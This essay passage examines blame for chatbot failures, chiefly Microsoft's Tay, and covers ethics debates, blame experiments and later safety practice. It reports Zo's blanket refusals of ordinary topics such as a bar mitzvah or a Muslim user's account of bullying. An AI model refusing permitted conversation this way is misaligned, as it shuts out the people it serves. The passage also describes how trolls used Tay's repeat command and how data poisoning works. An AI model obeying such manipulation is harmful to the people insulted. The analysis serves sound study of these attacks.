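The argument could also justify too much blame, because no precaution would be enough if developers were at fault whenever their software surprised them. It is more convincing as a demand that developers limit how far surprising output can spread, by using reviewers, a small audience or a slow rate of posting.

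Pip's company took none of these precautions, so by this argument it is equally at fault for all three replies. The troll's malice does not reduce the company's share of the blame, because it should have acted before he typed anything. If reviewers had been checking Pip's posts, they would have caught the replies before Roma readers saw them.

### What blaming the makers might cost

Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a Twitter bot that made paintings, thought that blaming bot authors for such exchanges was a sure way to halt progress in creative AI. "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" he wrote on Twitter. According to Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, he also said that people could get most reply bots to post something incendiary and that the owners could not control it. His argument is that many owners will stop making bots, including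 good ones, if they are blamed for posts they can't prevent.

In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson replied that the comparison with Photoshop confuses a tool for making things with a thing that somebody has made. Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and encouraged many people to talk to. If Tay had been a kit for building bots, and 4 percent of its users had built abusive ones, people might have condemned those users. Bryson added that people would still have talked about regulating the kit.

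She also denied that taking responsibility limits creativity in any meaningful way, and said that this was already established practice for Twitter bots. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes one example, the bot maker Darius Kazemi, who said that he took responsibility if even a very simple bot of his said something really bad. Kazemi was still making bots, although he had accepted the rule that Champandard feared. He took care to make them seem inhuman, because an insult from a bot that resembles a person hurts more.

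Microsoft did not stop building chatbots either, but it made Tay's successor, Zo, avoid politics and religion. So blame may make chatbots duller without stopping anyone from building them, which is a milder version of Champandard's warning. Blame may also fall harder on amateurs, who can't hire reviewers. Neither Champandard nor Bryson gave evidence of how many people blame had driven away.

Bryson's distinction is harder to apply to today's general-purpose chatbots, which are both finished products and tools for writing. If someone asks one for a racist speech and publishes it under their own name, the comparison with Photoshop seems fair, at least for the publishing. The comparison was much less fair for Tay, because its posts went out on Microsoft's account before any user had approved them.

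The same is true of Pip. If its company is like the maker of Photoshop, only the tester, who did nothing wrong, is left to answer for the third reply, and nobody owes the Roma readers an explanation. On Bryson's view, the company owes them an explanation for all three replies, and people can still condemn the troll.

Blame could also discourage public trials, which Lee had defended as necessary for discovering some kinds of misuse. Motherboard wrote that he had a good point, but criticised Microsoft for releasing Tay on Twitter without tools to handle abuse.

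Miller and colleagues object to the way Microsoft ran the Tay experiment, though they don't dispute that the company could learn something from it. A proper experiment has controlled conditions and volunteers, and they think a university's review board would probably have objected to this one. They compare Tay with a fatal crash in 2016 involving a Tesla on autopilot. The Tesla's driver had chosen to try the system, but the driver of the truck it failed to recognise had not. Many of the people Tay insulted hadn't chosen to take part either.

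Lee partly concedes this in his post for Microsoft. He writes that companies should enter public trials with great caution and improve step by step, "without offending people in the process", a standard Tay failed to meet.

Pip's company could have learned about its faulty filter from the tester alone, in a closed trial with volunteers. Such trials would not always work, since a determined troll may think of sentences that no tester would try. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for a public trial that follows private ones and whose results strangers don't see.

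### Sharing the responsibility

Some scholars have argued that users and makers acted together, rather than choosing between them. Neff and Nagy call this "symbiotic agency". They start from the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which people who lack the means to do something get others to do it for them, as when a person who can't write well asks a friend to draft a letter. They extend the idea to software. Users act through a chatbot, the chatbot's behaviour depends on what the users give it, and neither could produce the result alone, much as two species in a symbiosis need each other.

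This describes the dictated posts well. The trolls needed Tay to reach its large audience, and Tay would not have posted their slogans unless they had typed them.

Neff and Nagy use "agency" to mean what people and tools do when they interact, so they are not claiming that Tay intended anything. Their theory therefore concerns causal contribution and can't divide the blame. They ask whether the blame belongs to Tay, its coders, all Twitter users, a group of pranksters or the executives who commissioned the bot, but they don't choose. Their theory describes Pip's three conversations in the same way, although most people would treat the troll and the tester very differently.

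Bryson distinguishes between an agent, which is anything that changes its environment, even a chemical, and a moral agent, which is responsible for the change. She accepts that a society could make AI systems legally responsible for what they do, but thinks it better for people and companies to keep that responsibility. By her account, Tony Veale, another maker of Twitter bots, had told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency. Under her distinction, a bot can be an agent without relieving its maker of any responsibility.

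Miller and colleagues disagree with her on this point, because they think the software itself shares some responsibility with its developers and the people who train it. It is unclear what this adds in practice, since a program has no money to compensate anyone and loses nothing by apologising.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues offer a more practical division, between responsibility and accountability. They hold that everyone and everything involved is responsible for a bot's behaviour, including the developers, the users, the interaction and the surrounding environment, but that only the people who develop, design and release the bot are accountable for it. An environment can't be at fault, so "responsibility" here seems to mean little more than causal contribution.

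They assign accountability to the company alone because they think it should include preventing the next failure as well as explaining the last one. Users can't rewrite the software or decide where the company releases it, so in Tay's case accountability falls to Microsoft.

A critic might object that not holding users responsible for Tay's posts excuses trolls. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues reply that users must still account for their own messages. This distinction works when a user says something hateful and the bot answers in its own words, but it works less well for "repeat after me", where the user's message and Tay's post were the same sentence. In that case, it seems fairer to hold the user responsible for writing the sentence and Microsoft for publishing it.

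With that amendment, the proposal handles the Pip case sensibly. The company owes the Roma readers an explanation and a repair for all three replies. The troll must answer for a hateful message and the careless user for passing on something unread, but the tester can justify typing the same words.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave an argument that might excuse both makers and users. He begins with the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do.

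With ordinary machines, somebody usually has that control. If a person burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias thinks that machines which keep learning in use upset this arrangement. He imagines an office lift that adapts to how people move around the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The delay was not a simple defect either, because the lift learns by trial and error and has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, and he calls such cases a responsibility gap.

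He also observed that the maker of such a machine hands part of the control over it to its environment, which may include many users. This fairly describes what Microsoft said it planned for Tay.

Miller and colleagues in effect reply that even if nobody controlled what the machine did on the day, somebody made the earlier decision to release it. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly describe the dangers. But he doubts that a safe alternative would always exist. He argues that society can't do without learning machines for tasks such as medical diagnosis and traffic control, and that people often can't supervise them because the machines are too fast or no expert is available.

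Neither point helps Microsoft much. Society could easily have done without Tay, which the company had described as just for entertainment. A small team could also have supervised it.

Tay may not be an example of the responsibility gap. Matthias writes that errors are always the programmer's in a traditional program, where a programmer has written every instruction. A "repeat after me" rule would be a program of this kind. The gap could cover only posts that resulted from live learning, and there may not have been any.

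The argument leads to an odd result for Pip, which does learn. The troll had seen Pip complete such sentences, so he knew what would happen and chose it, which makes him responsible for the first reply. The second reply is the same and hurts the same readers. But nobody is responsible for it, because the careless user did not foresee it and the company could not have predicted it.

Matthias does not seem to regard the responsibility gap as an excuse for powerful companies. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

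### Many hands

Other philosophers have replied to Matthias that harm caused by AI usually has too many responsible people, not too few. This is closer to the "problem of many hands", which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about in 1996. In her cases people may well be at fault, but so many have contributed to a system that it is hard to identify who is.

Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues describe several levels at which it is hard to assign responsibility. Nobody in a company makes all the decisions about a product, and different teams build different parts. Those parts depend on software from elsewhere, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning involves more people, because one group may choose the data, another the training method and a third the test used to pick the best version. A company may also start from a model that another company trained for general use.

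Nissenbaum noticed that the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from the decisions behind it. When Tay posted something offensive, the most visible cause was the message a user had just sent. The decisions about Tay's source text, features and release on Twitter involved Microsoft's research division, the Bing team, a writing staff and perhaps whoever wrote some old chatbot rules. Readers could see the troll's message in a screenshot, but none of those decisions.

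Cooper and colleagues think engineers can address the difficulty of tracing a harm through all these stages. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies how to hold algorithms to account, told Popular Science much the same about Tay. He said people are behind almost every step of building a bot, so it might be possible to trace its mistakes back to them.

When many people worked on a chatbot, it is difficult to blame individuals fairly, but that is a poor reason for the company to say nothing. The company can explain the failure and repair it without naming anyone. The Roma readers may not need to know which of Pip's engineers neglected the filter.

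Nissenbaum also warned about the word "bug", because people who regard errors as a natural hazard of software stop asking whose fault they are. Meta came close to treating errors this way when it wrote that all conversational AI agents sometimes make unsafe remarks. Cooper and colleagues grant that the excuse is more plausible now than in 1996, since a statistical system will always make some errors. But a company that knows its chatbot will sometimes be offensive also has a reason to limit who sees its output.

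### Whether a troll can be a moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble.

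Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's built-in automatic braking. Yet within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

Elish applies the idea both to people who operate a machine and to drivers who ran into the back of Google's self-driving cars, perhaps because the cars behaved in ways the drivers didn't expect. The idea could therefore apply to a chatbot's user too.

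Elish's definition depends on control, so it can apply to trolls even though they were trying to cause a disaster and the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to prevent one. Someone who dictated a post to Tay chose every word of it and can fairly be blamed for those words. But that person had no control over whether the command existed, how fast Tay posted or whether anyone at Microsoft was watching. Some headlines about Tay blamed trolls for the whole failure, including the parts they didn't control, and the blame for those parts does fit Elish's definition.

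Even so, the idea of a moral crumple zone fits Tay only loosely. Elish writes that the technology in a moral crumple zone appears faultless, but Lee admitted that Tay had a vulnerability. The person in the crumple zone also bears most of the blame. Uber's safety driver faced possible criminal charges, while an anonymous crowd on 4chan had little to lose and may have enjoyed the attention.

Elish expects people to blame the wrong party soon after a widely reported accident, before investigators have established what happened. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its failures became public almost two years after the first overdose. By then inquiries had found a fault in the software, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Microsoft blamed Tay's users within about a day, when nobody outside the company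 could check what had gone wrong.

The idea fits Pip's other two users much better. If the company announces that "some users provoked Pip", the careless user shares the blame for a reply that he neither wanted nor expected. So does the tester, who was doing the company a favour. Yann LeCun's complaint about people "casually misusing" Galactica put the scientists who had found its errors in a similar position. If testers expect to be blamed, they have less reason to report the next fault to the company.

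## What experiments show about how people assign blame

Researchers can measure how much blame people give users for a chatbot's failure, whether or not users deserve it. They often use vignette experiments, in which participants judge short invented cases. Different participants read versions that differ in one detail, so if their average judgments also differ, that detail is the likely reason. Researchers can't isolate one detail by counting news stories, because real scandals differ in many ways at once.

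### Unfair decisions and harmful ones

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 Americans. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame an AI system, its developer and its user deserved. The "user" was the organisation that deployed the system, such as a hospital, not a person typing to a chatbot.

In the first experiment, 209 people read about Taylor, whose job application an AI system had rejected. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or said it rejected her because she was a woman. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital whose system classed Taylor as non-critical although she had symptoms of a heart attack. The outcome varied as well as the reason. After eight hours, either a doctor examined her and prescribed medication, or she died. The third experiment, with 538 people,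 added cases of kidney failure and of racial discrimination.

The table shows roughly what share of the variation in blame each detail accounted for, after controlling for the other details.

| Experiment and detail varied | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the organisation using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: reason given | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Heart attack: reason given | 2% | 6% | 2% |
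| Heart attack: outcome | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Heart and kidney cases: reason given | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Heart and kidney cases: outcome | 4% | 3% | 8% |

In the medical cases, a sexist or racist reason mainly increased blame for the developer, while a death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer decides how the system reaches its decisions, and the hospital decides whether to rely on them. The division isn't strict, since an unfair reason also increased blame for the employer in the hiring case. Even the largest effect left most of the disagreement between participants unexplained.

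Nobody in these vignettes provokes the system, so the result doesn't show whether people blame trolls more when a chatbot does more harm. Microsoft both developed Tay and used it. If the pattern carries over to chatbots, the company could attract blame both for building something that produced racist replies and for letting those replies hurt people.

Participants blamed the developer about as much when the system gave an innocent reason as when it gave none, and only a discriminatory reason clearly increased the blame. Lima and colleagues worry that developers could therefore write explanations that hide discrimination. A company explaining a scandal is similarly tempted to be vague, although the experiments did not test company statements.

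### When the user asks for the harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to testing how provocation affects blame. Its vignettes describe an AI system that hacks into bank accounts and steals money. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user only asks the system to make money, and the system decides to hack. In a third, the system also chooses the goal, because it has concluded that money would give it influence. About 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one version and rated the blame from 0 to 100.

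| What happens | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the system chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever had chosen the crime, but they also blamed the other party. They gave the AI system 47 points of blame when the user had ordered the crime, and they gave the user 50 points when the user had asked for nothing illegal.

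The Tay posts that users dictated resemble the first version, because the users chose the offensive words. Tay's remark about Ricky Gervais and Hitler is closer to the second version, as is the Bing chatbot's declaration of love to Kevin Roose. People who argued about what Tay did may therefore have disagreed about blame partly because they had different posts in mind. Screenshots that left out the user's instruction to repeat the words could also have added to the disagreement.

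In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of human and machine. When an AI system ordered a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed, the person scored about 87 and the system 57. A person who independently chose to hack scored 94, while an AI system that made the same choice scored 74. Participants seem to hold people to a stricter standard, perhaps because they think a person is freer to refuse.

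The researchers then added a developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors, and the user ordered the hacking. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money but left the system unsupervised. In the first version, participants blamed the user more than the developer, although they thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome. They judged the developer about equally harshly in both versions.

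That last result bears on Peter Lee's defence that Microsoft had failed to foresee one kind of attack. If people blame a company that didn't look for a danger about as much as one that found it and went ahead, not knowing is a poor excuse. But the two versions also differed in what the user did, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of what the company knew.

Adding the developer hardly changed how participants judged the AI system, but they judged the user less harshly. This was clearest when the user had asked only for money, even though in the new vignette that user was also at fault for leaving the system unsupervised. Similarly, when Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user who wanted money fell from 50 to 28.

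Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed the developer without blaming the user any less. Just mentioning another possible culprit seems to make the user look less guilty. But the comparison is between people from separate experiments, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

The vignettes also don't give the user's reason for ordering the crime. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that someone might give such an order to test the system's safety, and that participants might judge that person differently. They did not test such a case, so we can infer little from the figure of 87 about how people would judge someone like Pip's tester.

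### Whether blaming the machine excuses its maker

Lima and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot takes blame that belongs to its maker, a concern among some critics of press coverage. They sorted participants' written reasons and found that people who held the machine responsible gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others did, on the scale from 0 to 6, and also blamed the developer slightly more, by about 0.3 points. Perhaps they saw the developer as answerable for its machine, as an employer is for an employee.

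An older experiment by Shank and DeSanti (2018), which used vignettes based on already publicised AI failures, points to a different pattern. According to the summary in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a moral violation made participants judge the AI's conduct as more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, the programmers or the users. This suggests that a scandal can damage a chatbot's reputation without damaging its maker's, though it doesn't show that the AI took blame away from the people.

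Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows what can happen when people can no longer blame the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases, including a fake kidnapping and an AI system that deleted a business's files. The jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors whose answers to both cases passed a comprehension check, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once.

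The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 percent again. Three jurors had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript, but they redistributed the AI's 15 percent very differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
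| Another juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who answered 10, 55 and 35 transferred all of the AI's blame to the company. The juror who answered 12, 47 and 41 kept the human parties' shares in roughly their original proportions. The third juror cut the company's share by ten points and more than doubled the victim's.

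Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of blame toward the victim or the user "blame leakage". Assuming the company should have taken on the AI's whole share, leakage occurred in 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI. That standard is demanding because it counts even jurors who raised everyone's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for proportional increases, the figure was 27 percent. Even this may be too high, since some people change their answers when asked twice, and the study had no group that answered twice with the AI still included.

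The finding suggests that what happens after people blame the AI for a chatbot scandal matters, because someone still has to apologise or pay. A substantial minority of these jurors shifted part of the machine's fault to people who had not built or deployed it.

### Blame for ordinary users

In the next two studies, participants often blamed the users even though none of them were trolls. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts about seven invented conversations. In one, a chatbot offers a coin-toss game, wins three times in a row and coyly denies cheating. In another, it recommends a Hawaiian hotel inside a volcano.

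Some participants faulted the human in all seven conversations. They asked why the person had kept arguing or had not switched to another chatbot. "You can always just walk away," one said. Experienced users often complained that the person had written a poor prompt. Others blamed the programmers. Banks gives no count showing which view was more common. She analysed the interviews by herself, so another researcher might have sorted some remarks differently.

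Experienced users have some reason to blame the prompt, because they know that a better one often gets a better answer. But this is harsh on someone who asked for holiday advice. Like the 50 points for the user who only wanted money, it shows how a user with little control can end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that blame depended heavily on the kind of failure. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the chatbot and two the user. When a chatbot supplied academic references that looked invented, 13 held the chatbot responsible and 11 the company. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by excessive flattery, one of them arguing that users "just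 blindly trust" the chatbot.

According to Shi and colleagues, participants who noticed a trick and saw it as deceptive tended to blame deliberate design, while those who missed it or thought it normal more often blamed the model or the user. This is plausible, since a person who sees no trick has no reason to look for its designer. The totals are also consistent with this, as 29 of the 34 participants noticed the false counsellor but only 17 noticed the flattery.

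The evidence linking blame to whether people noticed a trick is still thin. Shi and colleagues do not report how blame differed between people who noticed a given trick and those who missed it. Before asking who was responsible, the interviewers also explained the trick to anyone who had missed it. People might simply blame a company more for a fake licence than for a compliment, whether or not they noticed the trick.

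One participant thought that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". Meta's warnings about BlenderBot 3 raise the same issue. No experiment seems to have compared how people assign blame with and without a warning from the chatbot's maker, so it is unclear whether a warning shifts blame toward users or toward the company.

On some services, the line between user and designer is unclear. Members of Character.AI can create chatbots and share them with other members. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that members disagree about who is responsible for what those chatbots write.

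### Apologies that point elsewhere

Research on robots suggests that blaming the user is a bad way to apologise. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites a finding that people preferred robots that blamed themselves for a mistake over robots that blamed the person or the team. There may be exceptions, as *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites another study in which humanlike agents regained trust better by blaming themselves, but machinelike ones did better by blaming their surroundings.

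Ashktorab and colleagues tested chatbot apologies by having 162 people repeatedly choose the better of two. One apology was just "I'm sorry", another explained the mistake, and another expressed sympathy for its effects. The mistakes were a wrong booking time, an invented academic reference and a sexist suggestion. In the last case, the chatbot recommended nursing or teaching to a woman called Alice, who had said she liked solving problems and working in teams.

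When the chatbot got a booking time wrong, participants preferred an apology that explained the mistake. When it invented a reference, they had no clear preference among the apologies. When it made a sexist suggestion, they preferred the sympathetic apology, and the explanatory one did no better than the bare apology. The explanation attributed the chatbot's "biased assumption" to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an attempt to shift the blame. Across all three mistakes, about 12 percent of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or blame-shifting.

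So people may distrust training data as an excuse even when it is an accurate explanation. But the apology about Alice also repeated the stereotype that women would like teaching, which could have annoyed participants by itself. Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people preferred, and a person can dislike an apology without assigning more blame.

A chatbot blaming its training data is also different from a company blaming its customers. No experiment seems to have tested an apology like Lee's, which accepted "full responsibility" and described a "coordinated attack" in the same post. The robot findings suggest that mentioning attackers would count against Microsoft. But the attackers were real, and people may be more forgiving when a company blames someone who did behave badly.

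### How the results compare with press coverage

The experimental results partly match those of the studies of news stories. When a user had chosen the harm, participants blamed the user more than the machine that carried it out, and the press likewise blamed Twitter users more often than Microsoft for Tay. Participants blamed the machine more when the user's request was innocent. In most stories about deaths linked to chatbots, journalists also treated the AI system's behaviour as the main cause.

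The results differ more over the company. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the developer harshly, while only about one in six stories about Tay held Microsoft responsible. One reason may be that the participants read vignettes in which the developer had ignored or skipped safety tests. Reporters covering Tay had no such information, and Lee had told them that Microsoft had tested Tay extensively.

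Experiments also differ from news coverage in that participants who see a rating scale for the developer have to choose a number, even if they would not otherwise have thought of the developer. A journalist can leave the company's fault out of a story. These experiments may therefore overstate how readily people think of blaming a company and understate how much blame depends on who is mentioned.

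Lima and colleagues' results suggest one way news coverage could have protected Microsoft from blame. In their medical cases, a patient's death increased blame for the hospital that relied on the AI. Few stories about Tay discussed the people it had insulted, so readers may have seen little harm to blame Microsoft for. A researcher could test this by giving people the same story about Tay with and without a paragraph on Zoë Quinn.

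## How the failures shaped safety practice

After Tay, Microsoft limited what its chatbots would discuss, security engineers wrote guidance about trolls, and researchers began paying people to attack chatbots. It is tempting to credit Tay with all of this, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. A scandal counts as the cause of a practice only if it passes three tests:

1. The practice came after the scandal.
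2. The people who introduced the practice cited the scandal.
3. No other reason explains the practice as well.

The second test can miss real influence, because a company is reluctant to mention its worst embarrassment in a product guide. It can also find influence where there was none, because authors like to include famous stories such as Tay's in their introductions.

### Tay as a victim of poisoning

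Data poisoning means tampering with the data a system learns from so that it later gives wrong results. Security researchers knew about it long before Tay. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, dates the earliest attacks to between 2006 and 2010. In one, the attackers put words typical of legitimate email into their spam. A filter trained on this spam learned to treat those words as suspicious and began blocking legitimate email.

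The survey cites Tay to show that poisoning is a practical concern. Research on poisoning predates Tay, which became the field's best-known public example.

The entry "Tay Poisoning" in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks kept by an American non-profit research organisation, gives the fullest version of this reading. It says that trolls used "repeat after me" to teach Tay racist language, which assumes a feedback loop in which Tay used its conversations as training data. If Tay had no such loop, the trolls did not poison it, and what they did was closer to publishing their own words under Microsoft's name.

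MITRE titled its catalogue entry "Tay Poisoning", but "Tay's unguarded repeat command" would have fitted the evidence at least as well. Another entry, "ClearviewAI Misconfiguration", is named after the company's own mistake. The facial recognition company had accidentally let any stranger register for access to its private code.

The catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint project of Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* opened with Tay and said the attack had alerted Microsoft to the danger. Microsoft's own announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), did not mention Tay. It cited a rise in attacks over the previous four years and a survey in which most organisations said they lacked the tools to protect their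 systems.

The best evidence that Tay affected what engineers worried about comes from a survey by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which one attack on a machine-learning system would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, and six chose model stealing, the next most common answer. (The published answers add up to 29, so they contain a small error.) The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, suggested that poisoning came first "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". One financial technology company said it feared an inappropriate recommendation "like attack on Tay".

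This evidence comes from one company and is qualified with "perhaps". The researchers had also limited the study to harm by malicious attackers, so nobody could answer that they most feared their own careless design.

By then, Microsoft's engineers had added trolling to their security reviews. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. They said they ranked it first because engineers had no standard way to detect it and often relied on unchecked public data. They told product teams to ask whether they were training on what users typed, what trolling would look like for their product, and whether they could return to an earlier version of a model after someone had contaminated it. One of their example attacks is "Conversational bots manipulated to troll benign users", which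 closely matches the common account of Tay, though they do not name Tay there.

Security engineers expect attacks, so when one succeeds they ask who left the system vulnerable. This puts responsibility on designers, although some of the security guidance can read as blaming users. Microsoft (2019) wrote of protecting "your AI and algorithms from abuse, trolling, and extraction", which makes the software the victim, much as the "baby robot" stories did. But Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that someone has already tampered with their data. On that assumption, a company that says "trolls attacked us" is describing conditions it should have planned for.

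The security approach is weaker on failures that involve no attacker. A Microsoft guide to ranking the seriousness of AI security problems covers only intentional, malicious behaviour. It would not cover Bing's declaration of love to Kevin Roose or a reference invented by Galactica.

Some of Microsoft's security guidance names Tay, including *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions*, which calls the attack on the chatbot an early example of data poisoning. These mentions don't show that Tay led to the guidance, because poisoning research was already a decade old and businesses were coming to depend on machine learning. Tay probably made engineers worry about poisoning sooner, and more than about other attacks.

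### Rules and barriers for users

A company can also try to control who uses a chatbot and how. When Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016, people had to request an invitation through the messaging app Kik. IT Pro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* described this as an attempt to stop abuse. Other companies release new products by invitation just to keep the number of users manageable, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of Tay's influence.

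In a later training unit, *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, Microsoft advised developers to publish a code of conduct for users, enforce it, and refuse access to people who use free speech as a cover for racist attacks. It also said that people should make the difficult decisions, because moderation "should never be left entirely to bots". Meta's pledge for BlenderBot 3 was a similar written rule for users.

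These rules give a company grounds to exclude a troll, but only after it notices the troll. They would have done little against the crowd of 4chan users, who could dictate a post in seconds. They are also not specific to chatbots, since websites had codes of conduct and banned people long before 2016.

### Using toxic text as a warning

Filtering training data fails the first test outright. Microsoft had described Tay's own data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" before anyone attacked it.

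After Tay, researchers learned that filtering does little against a user who is trying to get abuse out of a model, and some looked for ways to control the model while it generates text. Dinan and colleagues describe a 2021 method that uses a second model, an "anti-expert" trained on toxic language. The method raises the chance of words to which the anti-expert assigns a low probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has written "My neighbour is a" and gives "teacher" and an insult a 30 percent chance each of coming next. The anti-expert, a second model trained on toxic text, gives the insult 60 percent and "teacher" 10 percent. A simple way to combine the two models is to divide the chatbot's percentage for each word by the anti-expert's. "Teacher" then scores 3 and the insult 0.5, so "teacher" becomes six times as likely as the insult. Engineers who had deleted every toxic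 sentence would have nothing to train the anti-expert on.

Dinan and colleagues discuss Tay, but they connect this research mainly with the broader finding that models amplify the prejudice in their training data, even without provocation. This finding explains the research better than Tay does.

### Zo and the forbidden subjects

Microsoft's most visible change was to make Zo refuse whole subjects. VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot refuses to talk politics, unlike its scandal-prone cousin Tay* describes a reporter's test of Zo in its first days. Zo would not say how many elected representatives sit in Congress because it treated the question as too political. It wrote "Bye!" after three questions about Nazis and the alt-right, a far-right movement.

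Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes how its writer talked to Zo on and off for more than a year, testing the chatbot's limits by changing a word or two at a time. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened, but when she changed the message to "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim," it refused to talk about religion. It also dismissed her mention of a song played at her bar mitzvah, but responded cheerfully about going to church on Sunday.

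Zo apparently reacted to any flagged word, whatever the rest of the message meant. Such a rule is easy to implement, and it would have stopped some of what Tay posted. But it also shut out Jews and Muslims, whom a troll would have wanted to insult. A Muslim teenager who had never heard of Tay could tell Zo about being bullied and have it change the subject.

Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances" to protect Zo "from exploitation", but would not explain why "bar mitzvah" set off a refusal. Soon after Quartz asked about the problem, Zo's responses to a few of the words became somewhat milder.

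The filters also missed some controversial replies. In 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter, in its fourth message, that the Quran was "very violent", although the reporter had asked about healthcare. It also gave an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden when the reporter typed only bin Laden's name. A list of forbidden words can stop a message that contains one, but it can't stop a chatbot from raising the subject itself unless the software checks the chatbot's replies as carefully as the user's messages.

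Zo had the same technological backbone as Tay, according to BuzzFeed News. It had more filters, and Microsoft said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt the chatbot, but Zo still insulted a religion. Zo's conversational style came from public conversations and some private chats, which are the most likely source of the remark. The episode supports the view that Tay's source text was part of the problem, though Microsoft called such replies rare and said that Zo's technology had evolved.

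Microsoft told the reporter that it objected to the replies because they would not encourage someone to keep talking to Zo. That is an odd reason to object to an insult, and it suggests that the company was still judging the chatbot largely by how engaging it was.

Tay's clearest legacy is probably the length of Zo's list of forbidden subjects. Microsoft was already using the technique before Tay failed, since Tay had prepared replies about Eric Garner on the day it launched. VentureBeat raised another possible reason for Zo's caution, which was that Microsoft's XiaoIce also dodged questions about Tiananmen Square. But Chinese censorship hardly explains why an American chatbot would avoid the subject of a bar mitzvah, while Tay's praise of Hitler explains it very well. Microsoft came close to making the connection itself two months before Zo appeared, when David Forstrom, its director of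 conversational computing, called Tay "a learning experience."

### The end of learning in public

People who think Tay learned from trolls often conclude that a chatbot should not learn from the public while it is running. Most chatbots now don't, but there is little evidence that Tay is the reason.

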